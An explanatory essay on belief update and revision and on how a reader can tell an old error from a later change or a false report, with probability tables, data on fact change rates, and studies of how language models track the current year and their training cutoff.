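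Lang also works out which actions update can represent. The action must be possible in every state, and repeating it must change nothing. Putting a book on a table meets both conditions. Flipping a light switch doesn't, because a second flip undoes the first. Tossing a coin doesn't either.

The theory supports some inferences about the past, but only through a separate operation, which Lang calls reverse update. Suppose somebody orders the robot to make sure that the book or the magazine is on the floor, and the robot changes no more than it has to. If the book is on the floor afterwards, then either it was there already or neither of them was. The magazine can't have been there alone, because then the robot would have left everything as it was. This inference needs both the order and a later look at the floor, and plain update takes only the order as input.

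### What the existence of a report shows

Friedman and Halpern also object to the assumption that an observation carries no information beyond its content. They compare it to assuming that the agent observes a sentence picked at random from all those that are true at the time.

Friedman and Halpern give the example of a woman who is often outdoors and hardly ever in her basement, and whose children tend to leave the basement light on. If the light is on, it is more plausible that she is outdoors than in the basement. But if she *sees* that the light is on, she is probably in the basement, since she may not be able to see it from outside. Someone who considers only the sentence "the basement light is on", and not the fact that she saw it, draws the wrong conclusion about where she is. Friedman and Halpern recommend the approach used in control theory, which models how likely each observation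 is in each situation. Their setting allows this because it distinguishes a sentence from the fact that the agent has learned it.

The same is true of news. Newspapers report an appointment mostly when it happens, so an October news story about B's new job as chief executive is evidence of a recent change, and makes it less likely that B has been in charge since 2024. If somebody had instead picked "B is the chief executive" at random from all the true sentences about the company, it would be no evidence of when B started. A company directory that lists B as chief executive is much weaker evidence about the timing than the news story. A reader who wants to distinguish a change from an old mistake therefore needs to know what kind of document the sentence came from.

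### Explaining the news

The usual repair is to have the reader look for an explanation of an observation, and to allow that explanation to combine corrections with changes. Boutilier's *Generalized Update* (1995) argues that ordinary belief change involves both. In one example, a warehouse manager believes that it is snowing on Route 1 and expects several trucks to be late. One of them arrives on time. The truck may have sped through the snow, but more likely there was no snow. The arrival is a change in the world, and it also shows that an earlier belief of the manager's was wrong. The manager should now expect the other trucks to be on time too.

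Plain update has trouble with such cases because U3 requires every starting world to lead to some world where the new information is true. If a chemist is sure that a beaker contains acid and the litmus paper turns blue, update has to assume a change, such as somebody swapping the liquid, when the obvious conclusion is that the beaker held a base. In an earlier paper, Boutilier returns to Fred, the employee who works in either Purchasing or Finance. Fred's salary is raised to $90,000, and nobody in Finance may earn more than $80,000. The database should record the raise and also that Fred was already in Purchasing before it.

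Generalized update ranks explanations, each made up of a starting state, an event and an outcome. As in revision, 0 is the most plausible rank. An explanation's rank is the sum of the implausibility of the starting state, the implausibility of the event in that state, and the implausibility of the outcome given the event. The reader adopts the lowest-ranked explanations that fit what she has observed.

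In Boutilier's worked example, a woman believes she left her book on the patio (rank 0), though she may have left it indoors (rank 1). The book and the grass were dry. Since then, nothing may have happened (rank 0), it may have rained (rank 1), or somebody may have turned on the sprinkler (rank 2), which wets the grass but doesn't reach the patio. Each event's outcome is certain, so the outcomes add nothing to the sums of ranks.

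| Where the book was | What happened | Rank | Grass | Book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patio | Nothing | 0 | Dry | Dry |
| Patio | Rain | 1 | Wet | Wet |
| Patio | Sprinkler | 2 | Wet | Dry |
| Indoors | Nothing | 1 | Dry | Dry |
| Indoors | Rain | 2 | Wet | Dry |
| Indoors | Sprinkler | 3 | Wet | Dry |

If she sees only that the grass is wet, the best explanation is rain, and she concludes that her book is wet too. If she also learns that the book is dry, two explanations tie at rank 2. Either the book was on the patio and the sprinkler came on, or the book was indoors and it rained, so she no longer knows where she left it. If the sprinkler had rank 3 instead of 2, she would conclude that the book had been indoors.

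In plain update, as Boutilier's earlier model describes it, the reader looks for the best explanation separately for each starting world and never compares the results. That model satisfies all eight update postulates if "nothing happened" is always the most plausible event and if, whatever the news, some event could account for it. Generalized update compares explanations across starting worlds, so the news can correct a belief about the past.

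Belief extrapolation, developed in *Belief extrapolation (or how to reason about observations and unpredicted change)* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang, 2011), requires less information. The reader has a series of dated observations and knows of no action that would explain the differences between them. She assumes that things mostly stay as they are and looks for the changes that must have occurred, without needing a list of possible events. Lang classifies extrapolation as a kind of revision with dated sentences and treats the laboratories example as a case of it.

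Unlike plain update, this approach can leave open when a change happened. *Reasoning about unpredicted change and explicit time* (2024) explains dated observations by minimal sets of "surprises", each with the interval in which it occurred. *Possibilistic decreasing persistence* (2013) considers a fact that is true up to 10:00 and false from 10:30, with nothing known about the half hour in between. Likewise, a reader who knows that A was in office in January and B in October should believe that the change came sometime between those months, not just before she opened the article.

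Neither repair fully solves the borrowed-car example. Suppose extrapolation minimizes the number of changes. The fuel level has to change once, at some time between 1 and 4. A drive would need two more changes, because the car has to leave and come back. Extrapolation therefore no longer places the loss of fuel at the last moment, but it still implies that the car never moved. To suspect her husband, the woman needs to know that borrowing a car is a single, fairly common event with several effects. Generalized update can represent such an event, but Boutilier's formula covers only one time step. Boutilier also warns that the plausibility of a series of changes need not follow from the plausibility of each change alone.

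Friedman and Halpern suggest choosing a better ranking of whole histories, one that lets a surprising observation alter earlier beliefs as well as reveal a change. There are many histories to rank, since even a single yes-or-no fact has 1,024 possible histories over ten months. They propose simplifying the task by assuming that the plausibility of a change depends only on the current state of the world and not on how that state came about, so that the reader has to rank only single steps.

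### A new chief executive

The October article might word its news in several ways. Suppose the reader believes that A was chief executive in January and accepts whatever the article says.

| What the article says | Plain update | Revision of dated beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| B is chief executive | B is chief executive | B is chief executive now; A either left after January or wasn't in office then |
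| B took over from A in July | B is chief executive | A was chief executive until July, and B has been since |
| B has been chief executive since 2024 | B is chief executive | B is chief executive now and already was in January |

Plain update gives the same answer for three different reports, because a language without dates reduces them all to the same sentence about B. That answer is enough for a user who only wants to know who runs the company today, but not for one who asks about an earlier date.

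Friedman and Halpern prove that an agent's beliefs after an update are correct if her beliefs about the world before the change were correct and the report gives her sufficient information about the change. A report is sufficient if no other world that fits it is nearer to the old state of the world than the new state is. Whether a report is sufficient therefore depends on how the agent ranks worlds by nearness.

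If A really was chief executive in January and the company has since replaced only A, an article naming B as chief executive is enough for the reader to update correctly. The nearest world to January's in which B is chief executive is the actual one, where the rest of the company is as it was. But suppose another company has bought the business and replaced the chair of the board as well. If the article mentions only B, the nearest world still has the old chair, so the reader ends up with a false belief about who the chair is. The article might be enough if it also mentioned the takeover, provided the reader expected a buyer to replace the chair.

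The theorem rules out false beliefs but doesn't guarantee that the reader learns all she could. Suppose she knows that A and C held the two top posts in January, but not which of them was chief executive and which was finance director. The article reports that B has replaced A as chief executive. A was therefore chief executive, C was finance director, and C presumably still is. Plain update uses only the sentence "B is chief executive" and applies it to both starting worlds. In one, B replaces A and C remains finance director; in the other, B replaces C and A remains finance director. The reader still doesn't know who the finance director is, even though the article contained enough information to work it out. If her beliefs about January had been complete, she would have had nothing to work out, as with the laboratories on Tuesday.

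Plain update thus requires that the reader was right about the earlier situation, that she had no relevant gaps in her knowledge of it, and that the report covers every change she would not have expected. When a document contradicts a language model's stored knowledge, the model can't assume the first condition holds, because that knowledge may have been wrong.

### What the original distinction still explains

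Katsuno and Mendelzon's main examples came from databases, where update does what they wanted. Friedman and Halpern accept that database users may well supply enough information about each change, but doubt that this holds for systems that reason about actions. The same document can both make a change and serve as evidence of one. The board's resolution to appoint B makes B the chief executive when it enters the company's own register, whereas a newspaper's account of the resolution is only evidence that this happened.

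Update also fits an agent that acts without seeing the result. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, give the example of a user who deletes a file and knows it is gone because she knows what the command does. A language model that runs such a command and gets no output is in the same position. If it then lists the folder's contents, it makes an observation, and should be ready to find that the deletion failed or that the file never existed.

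Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Lang and colleagues define update as progression by an action, or by an outside event that the agent knows to have occurred. Update can still follow an observation. In their example, a woman goes to bed believing that the lawn is dry, and in the morning she sees that it is wet. She first revises her belief about the lawn, then infers that it must have rained, and finally updates by the effects of rain, concluding that the road is wet too. A reader of the October article could likewise treat it as an observation, and so as evidence that the company appointed B. The appointment is then the input for update, and she works out what it changes, such as who signs the accounts from now on.

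Hunter and Delgrande (2011), in *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations*, also keep both operations. In their account, some actions lead an agent to revise her beliefs and others lead her to update them, and the two operations interact in complicated ways. Boutilier's generalized update also supports part of the traditional view. It satisfies all the AGM postulates when "nothing happens" is the only possible event, which formally confirms that revision without dates suits an unchanging world.

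Revision with dated beliefs still requires knowledge about change, because the AGM postulates contain no information about how one month's facts bear on the next month's. Somebody has to supply that information, either through separate assumptions that heads stay in post, as in Lang's laboratory example, or through the nearness rankings used in update.

The difference between an error and a change also remains, as two conclusions that a reader may draw from the same article. A reader could satisfy R1 to R6 while always giving up her belief about January, and so treat every contradiction as her own mistake. She could also satisfy them while always giving up persistence where a fact can change, and so never discover that she had been wrong about who held an office.

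## How could a reader tell error, change and a false report apart?

A reader who has probabilities for a mistake in the old belief and for a change, such as a company replacing its chief executive, can calculate which better explains the contradiction. She can also include the possibility that the document is false. Always assuming a mistake, or always assuming a change, is a poor policy because it ignores how often each happens.

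### Three explanations and four numbers

Suppose again that a model's stored knowledge names A as chief executive and a supplied document names B. If the model learned an error, its belief about A was already wrong at the training cutoff. If the facts changed, the belief was right at the cutoff and the company has replaced A since. If the document is false, A is still in office.

The reader needs the probability p that her belief was right at the cutoff, the probability q that a document of this kind is right, the change rate r, and the elapsed time t in years. If the change rate is constant, a fact that was true at the cutoff is still true with probability e^(−rt) and has changed with probability 1 − e^(−rt). For each explanation, the reader multiplies the probability of the situation by the probability that a document would contradict her belief in that situation. She then divides each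 product by the sum of the three products.

The numbers in this example are assumed. The belief was right at the cutoff with probability 0.97, the change rate is 0.12 a year, two years have passed, and documents are right 95 percent of the time.

| Explanation | Formula | Product | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | p × (1 − e^(−rt)) × q | 0.97 × 0.2134 × 0.95 = 0.197 | 75% |
| Old error | (1 − p) × q | 0.03 × 0.95 = 0.029 | 11% |
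| False document | p × e^(−rt) × (1 − q) | 0.97 × 0.7866 × 0.05 = 0.038 | 14% |

The result depends heavily on the elapsed time and the kind of fact, so the next table varies both and keeps the other assumptions. Nine months is the gap between a January cutoff and an October article. A birth year has a change rate of zero.

| Belief and elapsed time | Change | Old error | False document |
|---|---|---|---|
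| Chief executive, two years | 75% | 11% | 14% |
| Chief executive, nine months | 52% | 19% | 29% |
| Chief executive, one month | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| Birth year, any time | 0% | 37% | 63% |

After one month, a document that contradicts the reader's belief is probably false, even if its source is right 95 percent of the time, because her belief is right with probability 0.96. In general, she should prefer the document when the source's reliability, q, is greater than p × e^(−rt), the probability that her belief is still true. That probability falls to 0.95 after about two months and to 0.76 after two years. After about five months, a change becomes the most probable explanation for the contradiction. A language model that underestimates the elapsed time will therefore reject correct documents.

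For a birth year, waiting makes no difference, and the answer depends on which source is more reliable. If the obituary came from a source that is right 99 percent of the time, the probability of an old error would rise from 37 to 75 percent. A second obituary with the same year would raise it to at least 92 percent, even if each were right only 95 percent of the time. This holds only if the two writers worked independently, because an obituary copied from the other would add no evidence.

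### Where change rates come from

The formula e^(−rt) comes from research on planning. In *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection*, Dean and Kanazawa (1989) described a system for a robot foreman that directs truck loading at a factory. Most planning systems of the time assumed that a fact stays true until some event makes it false, so they had to predict that event before they could stop treating the fact as true. Dean and Kanazawa pointed out that this is often impossible. A commuter who leaves a newspaper on a train can be fairly sure that it will be gone the next time he rides that train, but he is unlikely to predict what will remove it or when.

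They gave each kind of fact its own survivor function, the probability that the fact is still true after a given time. In one example, the probability that a truck is still at the dock falls by 5 percent every 15 minutes, which leaves 81 percent after an hour. The system learned these functions by recording how long earlier instances had lasted. More recently, *HALO* (2025) used the same kind of decay to filter outdated facts out of a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. The paper describes decay by its half-life, which is 5.8 years for a change rate of 0.12 a year.

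For chief executives, the assumed rate is close to the measured one. The search firm Korn Ferry's *2025 Global CEO Succession in Large- and Mid-Cap Companies* found that 411 of more than 3,600 companies, or 11 percent, changed chief executive in 2025, a rate of about 0.12. *Global CEO Turnover Index* (O'Kelley, Sanderson and Combe, 2026) counted 59 departures in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. Korn Ferry found higher turnover at state-owned enterprises (15 percent) than at other companies (10 percent).

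Other facts change faster. In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) used a set of questions whose answers depend on the date. Between 2018 and 2021, 48 percent of the answers changed, a rate of about 0.22 a year. The rate for all facts would be much lower, because the set leaves out questions with fixed answers, such as birth years. Zhang and Choi also trained small language models to predict how long a fact would last, using durations from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. The models' predictions were within three years of the truth for 65 percent of the facts in these questions, compared with 11 percent for always guessing the average.

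Counting Wikidata edits can overestimate how often facts change, because not every edit reflects a change in the world. Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues (2026), in *WiDiff*, note that edits may reflect events in the world, corrections of errors, or vandalism, which are much the same three explanations that the reader of a document has to consider. Editors also add facts late. Shrinivasan and Razniewski (2022), in *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?*, sorted 200 changes to the entries of Premier League footballers by hand. They found that 9 percent reflected a change in the world, 62 percent were late additions and 29 percent were corrections, so counting every edit as a change would have overestimated the change rate about elevenfold.

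Even a deletion doesn't by itself show whether a fact was wrong or out of date. *Wikidated 1.0* (2021) offers two explanations for facts that editors removed long after adding them. The world may have taken that long to change, or nobody may have noticed an old mistake in a less popular entry.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. It implies that a fact that has been true for ten years is as likely to change next year as one that became true yesterday. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, studied how long values lasted in 107 Wikipedia articles and 1,163 simulated patient records, and found that older values were less likely to be replaced in every group except chemotherapy drugs. The paper fits a Weibull distribution, in which a value lasts at least a time t with probability e^(−(t/τ)^κ). The scale τ is a typical lifetime, and a shape κ below 1 means that the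 risk of change falls with age. With an assumed scale of eight years and a shape of 0.7, a new fact has a 32 percent chance of changing within two years, while one that has already lasted ten years has a 15 percent chance of changing in the next two. However, Karhade's data come from Wikipedia edits and a simulator, so they don't establish that facts about the world follow this pattern.

Chief executives leave at a constant rate only roughly. At 0.12 a year, 30 percent of those who leave would have served less than three years, and Korn Ferry found 35 percent. Their average time in office would be 8.3 years, but Korn Ferry found 5.9, and O'Kelley and colleagues found 7.1 in a different set of companies.

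Some changes also follow a calendar. The holder of an elected office rarely changes in the month before an election and often changes soon after it, so a reader who knows the election date should use it instead of an average. *A Model for Reasoning About Persistence and Causation* (Dean and Kanazawa, 1989) uses one probabilistic network to combine knowledge about causes with knowledge about how long facts tend to last.

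### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that all documents are equally likely to be right and that all beliefs were equally likely to be right at the cutoff. But a model is more likely to be wrong about the head of a small firm than about the head of a famous one, and a company's own announcement is more reliable than an anonymous post.

Friedman and Halpern point out that most observations carry information beyond their content. The formula ignores this information, so it gives a news story about an appointment too little weight as evidence of a recent change. The possibility of a hoax counts against a recent change, because a hoax's writer sets out to contradict what people believe.

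A document can also be false about the present only because it is old. If B held the post in 2022 and A took over later, a 2022 page that names B was right when it appeared. The calculation counts the page as false, which is correct for a question about today, but the page is still good evidence of who held the post in 2022.

The belief and the document may both be wrong, as when C has replaced A but the article names B. With the numbers for two years, such cases would make up at most about 4 percent of all contradictions. A reader can also use the name itself. If B was A's deputy, a change is more likely than the formula gives, but if B runs a company with a similar name, the writer has probably confused the two companies.

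Nobody seems to have measured how often each explanation is right for the documents that language models receive. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had experts label the causes of disagreement among Google search results for 458 questions. The experts attributed 62 cases to outdated information and 5 to misinformation. The researchers suggest that search engines keep most misleading pages out of the top results. They also warn that their questions came from sets known to produce conflicts, so the counts don't show how common each cause is in ordinary searches. The labels cover disagreements among documents, not between a document and a model's stored knowledge.

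### Dates and wording

The most useful date is when the event happened. If the October article reports that B took over in July 2026, after the January cutoff, that points to a change. If it reports that B has been in charge since 2024, a change since the cutoff can't explain the contradiction. That leaves an old error, with a probability of about 39 percent, or a false document, with about 61 percent, under the assumptions for nine months.

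The publication date is weaker evidence because it shows only the latest a past event could have happened. An article from October 2026 may describe an appointment made in 2024. An article from before the cutoff is more informative because it can't report a change that happened after the cutoff, although it may announce one in advance.

In Shrinivasan and Razniewski's sample from Wikidata, the best sign of a real change was a start date within the study period. Values with such a date were real changes 83 percent of the time, and 87 percent of the real changes had one. When the researchers counted every new value for a property that already had one as a real change, they were right only 23 percent of the time.

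Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2024), in *WikiFactDiff*, also used start and end times to compare Wikidata in January 2021 and February 2023. They labelled facts as new, obsolete or static, and discarded cases where the type of change was unclear. Of 327,688 updates, 32,875 replaced one fact with another. Nearly half added a kind of information that an existing entry had lacked, and the researchers could not guarantee that the fact itself was new in these cases.

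Words of succession, such as "replaced", "succeeded" or "since May", also favour a change. Shrinivasan and Razniewski trained simple classifiers to predict from Wikipedia articles whether a fact had changed between 2017 and 2020. For footballers' teams, words such as "new", "contract" and "sign" counted towards a change, and for politicians' offices, "elected" and "vote" did. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, was 0.83 for footballers' teams but only 0.64 for football clubs' head coaches, where guessing would give about 0.5. When the researchers predicted changes for footballers by hand, explicit statements such as "X moved from Barcelona to Real Madrid in 2018" helped most.

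Such words distinguish a change from an old error much better than from a false document. Suppose that "replaced" is ten times as common in reports of recent changes as in documents that contradict an old error. In the nine-month example, the word would reduce the probability of an old error from 19 to 2 percent. But a hoax about a new chief executive would also contain "replaced", and so would an article by a reporter who had misread a press release. If the word is as common in false reports as in reports of recent changes, the probability of a false document rises from 29 to 35 percent, and that of a change from 52 to 63 percent.

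A document that mentions the former state gives better evidence of change. An article reporting that B took over from A matches the reader's belief about January and differs only on what came later. A writer who has confused two companies is unlikely to name the right predecessor by chance, so the match supports both the old belief and the article, though a careful hoaxer could also look up A's name. Wikidata records former states in a structured form. Elizabeth II's entry still lists her as Head of the Commonwealth, with a start date in 1952 and an end date in 2022, so a reader can see that the statement was once true.

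Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, use a similar test to classify disagreements among documents. If every statement was true at some time, the conflict is temporal, and if some statement is factually wrong, it is misinformation. When a document contradicts a model's stored knowledge, the reader needs a stricter test and has to ask whether the belief was true at the model's cutoff, not whether it was ever true. Suppose that A left in 2024 and the model never learned of it. "A is chief executive" was once true, so the conflict is temporal under the paper's rule. But the belief was already wrong at the cutoff in January 2026. If the model recorded a change after that date, it would still wrongly answer that A was chief executive in March 2025.

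A false document often contains no sign that it is false. In one of Cattan and colleagues' examples, a page gives 30 May 2017 as the release date of a television season. The season began on 4 April, and its last episode came out on 30 May. A reader can find the mistake only by comparing the page with another source.

Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, tested how well current systems detect these signs. They used Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, and eleven specialised classifiers to identify the causes of conflict in Cattan and colleagues' questions. Removing the publication dates did not significantly change any system's accuracy. Khatri and colleagues infer that the systems recognise outdated pages from their content, including phrases such as "former" and "as of".

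They also took 96 questions on which the sources agreed and altered one source to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini labelled 52 percent of these cases as misinformation, along with 3 percent of the unaltered ones. The classifiers caught between 7 and 67 percent, and those that caught the most also raised the most false alarms. Most classifiers gave the misinformation label a higher probability when a source was false, even if it wasn't their top answer. A system that reported these probabilities could therefore warn a user in cases where its top answer alone would not.

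### Cases that don't fit neatly

In 2006, the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Pluto had not changed, and the decision did not show that anyone had been wrong about its size or orbit. A reader can separate her beliefs about Pluto from her beliefs about its classification. "Astronomers class Pluto as a planet" is a mutable fact that stopped being true in 2006, while her beliefs about Pluto stay the same. "How many planets were there in 1990?" then has two defensible answers: nine by the classification of the time and eight by the present one.

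Such reclassifications are common in databases. *MQuAKE* (2023) compared Wikidata in April 2021 and April 2023 and found that most differences were changes in how it classified things, such as moving the French *Encyclopédie* from "encyclopedia" to "written work". Shrinivasan and Razniewski count a switch from "UK" to "Britain" as a correction, although the old label wasn't wrong.

With statistics, the reader needs to know which period each figure describes. If a statistics office first reports growth of 2.1 percent for the spring and later revises it to 1.8 percent, the second figure corrects the first because both describe the same months, though it is still true that the office first published 2.1. If the office instead reports 1.8 percent for the summer, that figure does not correct the spring one. *WikiFactDiff* treats a fall in Japan's recorded population from 125.96 to 125.44 million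 as a change, whereas Shrinivasan and Razniewski treat an adjustment of Cristiano Ronaldo's height from 185 to 185.4 centimetres as a correction.

A constant rate of change is a poor model for such figures. A population changes every day, but the official figure stays the same until somebody publishes a new one, which will almost certainly be different. A reader who knows the publication schedule can therefore predict when a figure will go out of date much better than one who knows only the average rate of change.

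A company may also announce a change before it takes effect. In 2025, according to Korn Ferry, boards named the successor before the old chief executive left in 53 percent of cases, and these successors had 75 days to prepare. If 11 percent of companies change chief executive each year, then at any moment about one company in eighty has named a successor who has not yet taken over. An article about B's appointment is then correct, but A still runs the company. To answer a question about the present, the reader needs to know today's date and the date B takes over. In another 23 percent of cases, the board named a successor only after the old chief executive had left, so for a time neither A nor the eventual successor held the post. The calculation ignores this possibility.

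Changes can also be temporary. Suppose the board removes A in March, appoints B, and brings A back in June. A reader who finds only an April article naming B will wrongly conclude that B is in charge today. If she then finds a July page naming A, she may wrongly dismiss the April article as false. If she knew the dates of both changes, she could tell that B was in charge in April and A is in charge today. A database may contain the same sequence, A, B and A again, because a vandal entered B and another editor restored A, in which case B is wrong for every date.

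Finally, an old error and a change can occur together. Suppose A left in 2024, C took over, and B replaced C in July 2026. The calculation counts this as an old error because the belief about A was wrong at the cutoff. Using the two-year numbers and assuming the same change rate for C, about 2 of the 11 percentage points for old errors would also involve a later change. A reader can't tell this from an article that reports only B's appointment. If the article mentions that B took over from C, she can correct her belief about January and record the change in July. But she can't yet answer the question about March 2025, because the article doesn't say when C replaced A.

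## Do language models know how much time has passed?

The elapsed time is today's date minus the training cutoff. It should be the easiest of the four numbers in the calculation to find, but a model's weights don't track the date. They are the same two years after release as on the day of release, and in the training text the present is never later than the cutoff. Unless its input contains a date, a model can only guess how long ago its training text ended. It also has to know its own cutoff, which many models get wrong.

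### Two ways to find a model's year

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford (2026) used two methods to find the year a model treats as the present. The first uses verb tense. For every year from 1950 to 2050, they gave the model a prompt like "In 1960 there" and compared the probability that the next word is a past form ("was" or "were") with the probability that it is a present or future form ("is", "are" or "will"). The model's tense-based year is the first one for which the present and future forms together are more probable than the past forms.

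They tested 13 base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. On average, the tense-based year was 0.85 years, or about ten months, from the training cutoff. Eight models placed the present a year or two before their cutoff, four matched it, and only OLMo2-7B placed it later, by a year. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error slightly, to 0.75 years, but moved OLMo2-7B's present to January 2029.

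The training data for the OLMo2 models is public, so the researchers could count how often each tense follows "In [year] there". These frequencies were close to the probabilities the models gave each tense. When training moved to a second, smaller collection of text, the tense-based year of OLMo2-7B rose from 2022 to 2024, and the year implied by the counts rose from 2020 to 2024. The tense-based year thus reflects the training text, and it implies that almost no time has passed, no matter when somebody uses the model.

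The second method is to ask the model directly. The researchers gave each model ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the answers. Base models did badly. OLMo2-1B's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good answers, the same model answered 2023 every time, which was both its cutoff year and the most common year in those examples. When the researchers shifted every year in the examples by a fixed amount, the model's answer shifted too. When they removed all examples containing years, the model consistently answered 2021. Fine-tuning therefore makes the answers consistent, and the dates in the examples largely determine which year the model gives.

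The two years also depend on different parts of the network. In OLMo2-7B, the researchers found a single direction in the model's activations that controls tense, located at the last token of the year in the prompt, across layers 4 to 22. When they ran the model on an early year but replaced this component with its value from a late year, the predicted verb usually changed to match the late year. Substituting a random direction gave the expected tense in only 14 percent of cases, the share in which the same tense was correct for both years anyway. For the direct question, they switched off a few layers at a time and found no such pattern, because the parts that mattered varied with the wording.

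A third measure gives yet another set of years. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, had models rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, reasoning that a model distinguishes neighbouring years best near its present. The estimated present was 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B and 2024 for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues warn that other factors influence these estimates, and they assume 2025 in the rest of their analysis.

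### What a date in the prompt changes

Developers usually tell a model the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried "The current year is" followed by each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B that had seen such a line during fine-tuning then stated the right year in 94.6 percent of cases, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched the prompt in 1.7 percent. Larger and newer models had the same gap. Qwen3.5-9B stated every year correctly, but its tenses matched the year in 1.1 percent of cases. Qwen3.5-27B had the best result for tense, at 53.3 percent.

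Editing the weights could change either year, but no edit changed both. An edit aimed at tense brought the tense-based year to within six years of each of eight target years, while the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. An edit aimed at the stated year left the tense-based year between 2020 and 2023.

The 1.7 percent figure represents six years out of 351, most of which were decades or centuries away from any date a user would supply. Whatever the prompt, the tense-based year of OLMo2-1B stayed between 2019 and 2030. People use a model with a 2023 cutoff in 2024, 2025 or 2026, but the study gives no separate success rate for such years. Of the eight targets it reports in detail, the nearest future one was 2029, and the tense did match there. For 2041, the tense-based year was 2024. The study therefore shows clearly that a stated date doesn't control tense in general, but it is weak evidence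 about gaps of one to three years.

The researchers also didn't test how a model reads a document. If an article dates the event, a model can compare that date with its cutoff and doesn't need to know how much time has passed. The elapsed time matters more when the document doesn't date the event. A model that works out its answer in writing can then use the stated year, which a prompt shifts easily. The risk is in what the model doesn't write out. A model told that the year is 2026 might still continue "In 2025 there" with "will be", describing a finished event as a future one. It is an open question whether a model judges a document's plausibility by the stated year or the tense-based one.

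### Where a model's knowledge ends

To work out how much time has passed, a model also needs a date to count from. Developers publish a training cutoff, but the model may not be well informed up to that date. Cheng and colleagues showed this in 2024 by testing how well models predicted versions of the same texts from successive months. They took the month that a model predicted best as its effective cutoff. RedPajama-7B had training data up to June 2023, but its effective cutoff was June 2019. For OLMo-7B and a Falcon model, the gap was about three years. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) summarises the causes that Cheng and colleagues found as incomplete removal of duplicates and old content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

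Van Adrichem and colleagues treat such gaps as errors of the method, averaging 2.71 years across their 13 models. But the method may be correctly measuring the effective cutoff, which is the date that the training text as a whole fits best. The stated cutoff is the date of the newest training text. A reader who wants to know how likely her beliefs are to be out of date needs something closer to the effective cutoff.

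Pęzik and colleagues measured knowledge of events directly by asking 35 models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 2, and an algorithm identified dates at which the scores dropped sharply. Grok 4 averaged about 1.7 until late 2024, which agrees with its developer xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 until December 2024 and 0.05 after that. The last drop fits Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025, but the model's knowledge had begun to decline almost two years earlier.

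More than half of the models had at least two such boundaries, and thirteen models, from nine developers, have one in February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the boundaries correspond to different phases of training, but it would be odd for nine training schedules to coincide. A change in the questions, or in the text available on the web, seems more likely. Refusals also lower the scores. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 47 percent of the questions about the middle period, and a model may decline a question even if its training text contained the answer.

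A model's own statement of its cutoff is less accurate than either the developer's date or the measured one. Grok 4's stated cutoff was late 2023, about a year too early. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the stated cutoff was September 2021, although OpenAI gives July 2024 and the benchmark found September 2023. Suppose somebody runs that model in December 2026 and tells it the date. More than five years have passed since the model's stated cutoff, but less than two and a half since OpenAI's date. With a change rate of 0.12 a year, the probability that a company has replaced its chief executive would be 47 percent over the first period and 25 percent over the second.

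A model sees relatively little writing about the last months before its training cutoff, because people go on writing about an event for years. If its training data ends in July, it has seen only the first few weeks of writing about June. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on data up to July 2025, but *Claude Fable 5.1*, a documentation page that compares several models, lists February 2025 as the end of its reliable knowledge. If a company replaced its chief executive in April 2025 and the model missed it, the mistake counts as an old error when the reader counts from July and as a change when she counts from February. She should measure elapsed time from the same date she uses for the probability that her belief was right.

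Language models can give outdated answers even when a change was well documented before their training cutoff. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked the OLMo2 models about 18 recurring events, such as which city had hosted the most recent Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was correct at their cutoff for only 4 percent of the prompts, and an older, once-correct answer for 81 percent. These are small models, but if a document contradicted one of those older answers, the answer would already have been wrong at the model's cutoff.

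A model's knowledge can also extend past its stated cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call cutoffs "more of a guideline than a guarantee", partly because the user ratings that developers collect for later training can contain newer facts. In their example, a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 said there was no public record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When the system prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, the model named the correct date, November 15. They acknowledge that this may have been a guess, because October newspapers had discussed a possible visit. They advise allowing a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff, though only the release date is a strict limit.

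### The gap for current models

For the leading models, the gap between cutoff and release is now a few months, and most of the time between cutoff and use passes after release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and won't retire it for at least a year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's cutoff as April 30, 2026. Amazon's cloud service launched the model on September 8 and will offer it for at least a year, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, that model's cutoff is March 2026, but its knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains. Times in the table start from the end of the stated month.

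| Model | Stated cutoff | Gap at release | Gap in early December 2026 | Gap at earliest retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 2 months | 5 months | 14 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 4 months | 7 months | 16 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | – | 8 months | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, some domains | January 2025 | – | 22 months | – |

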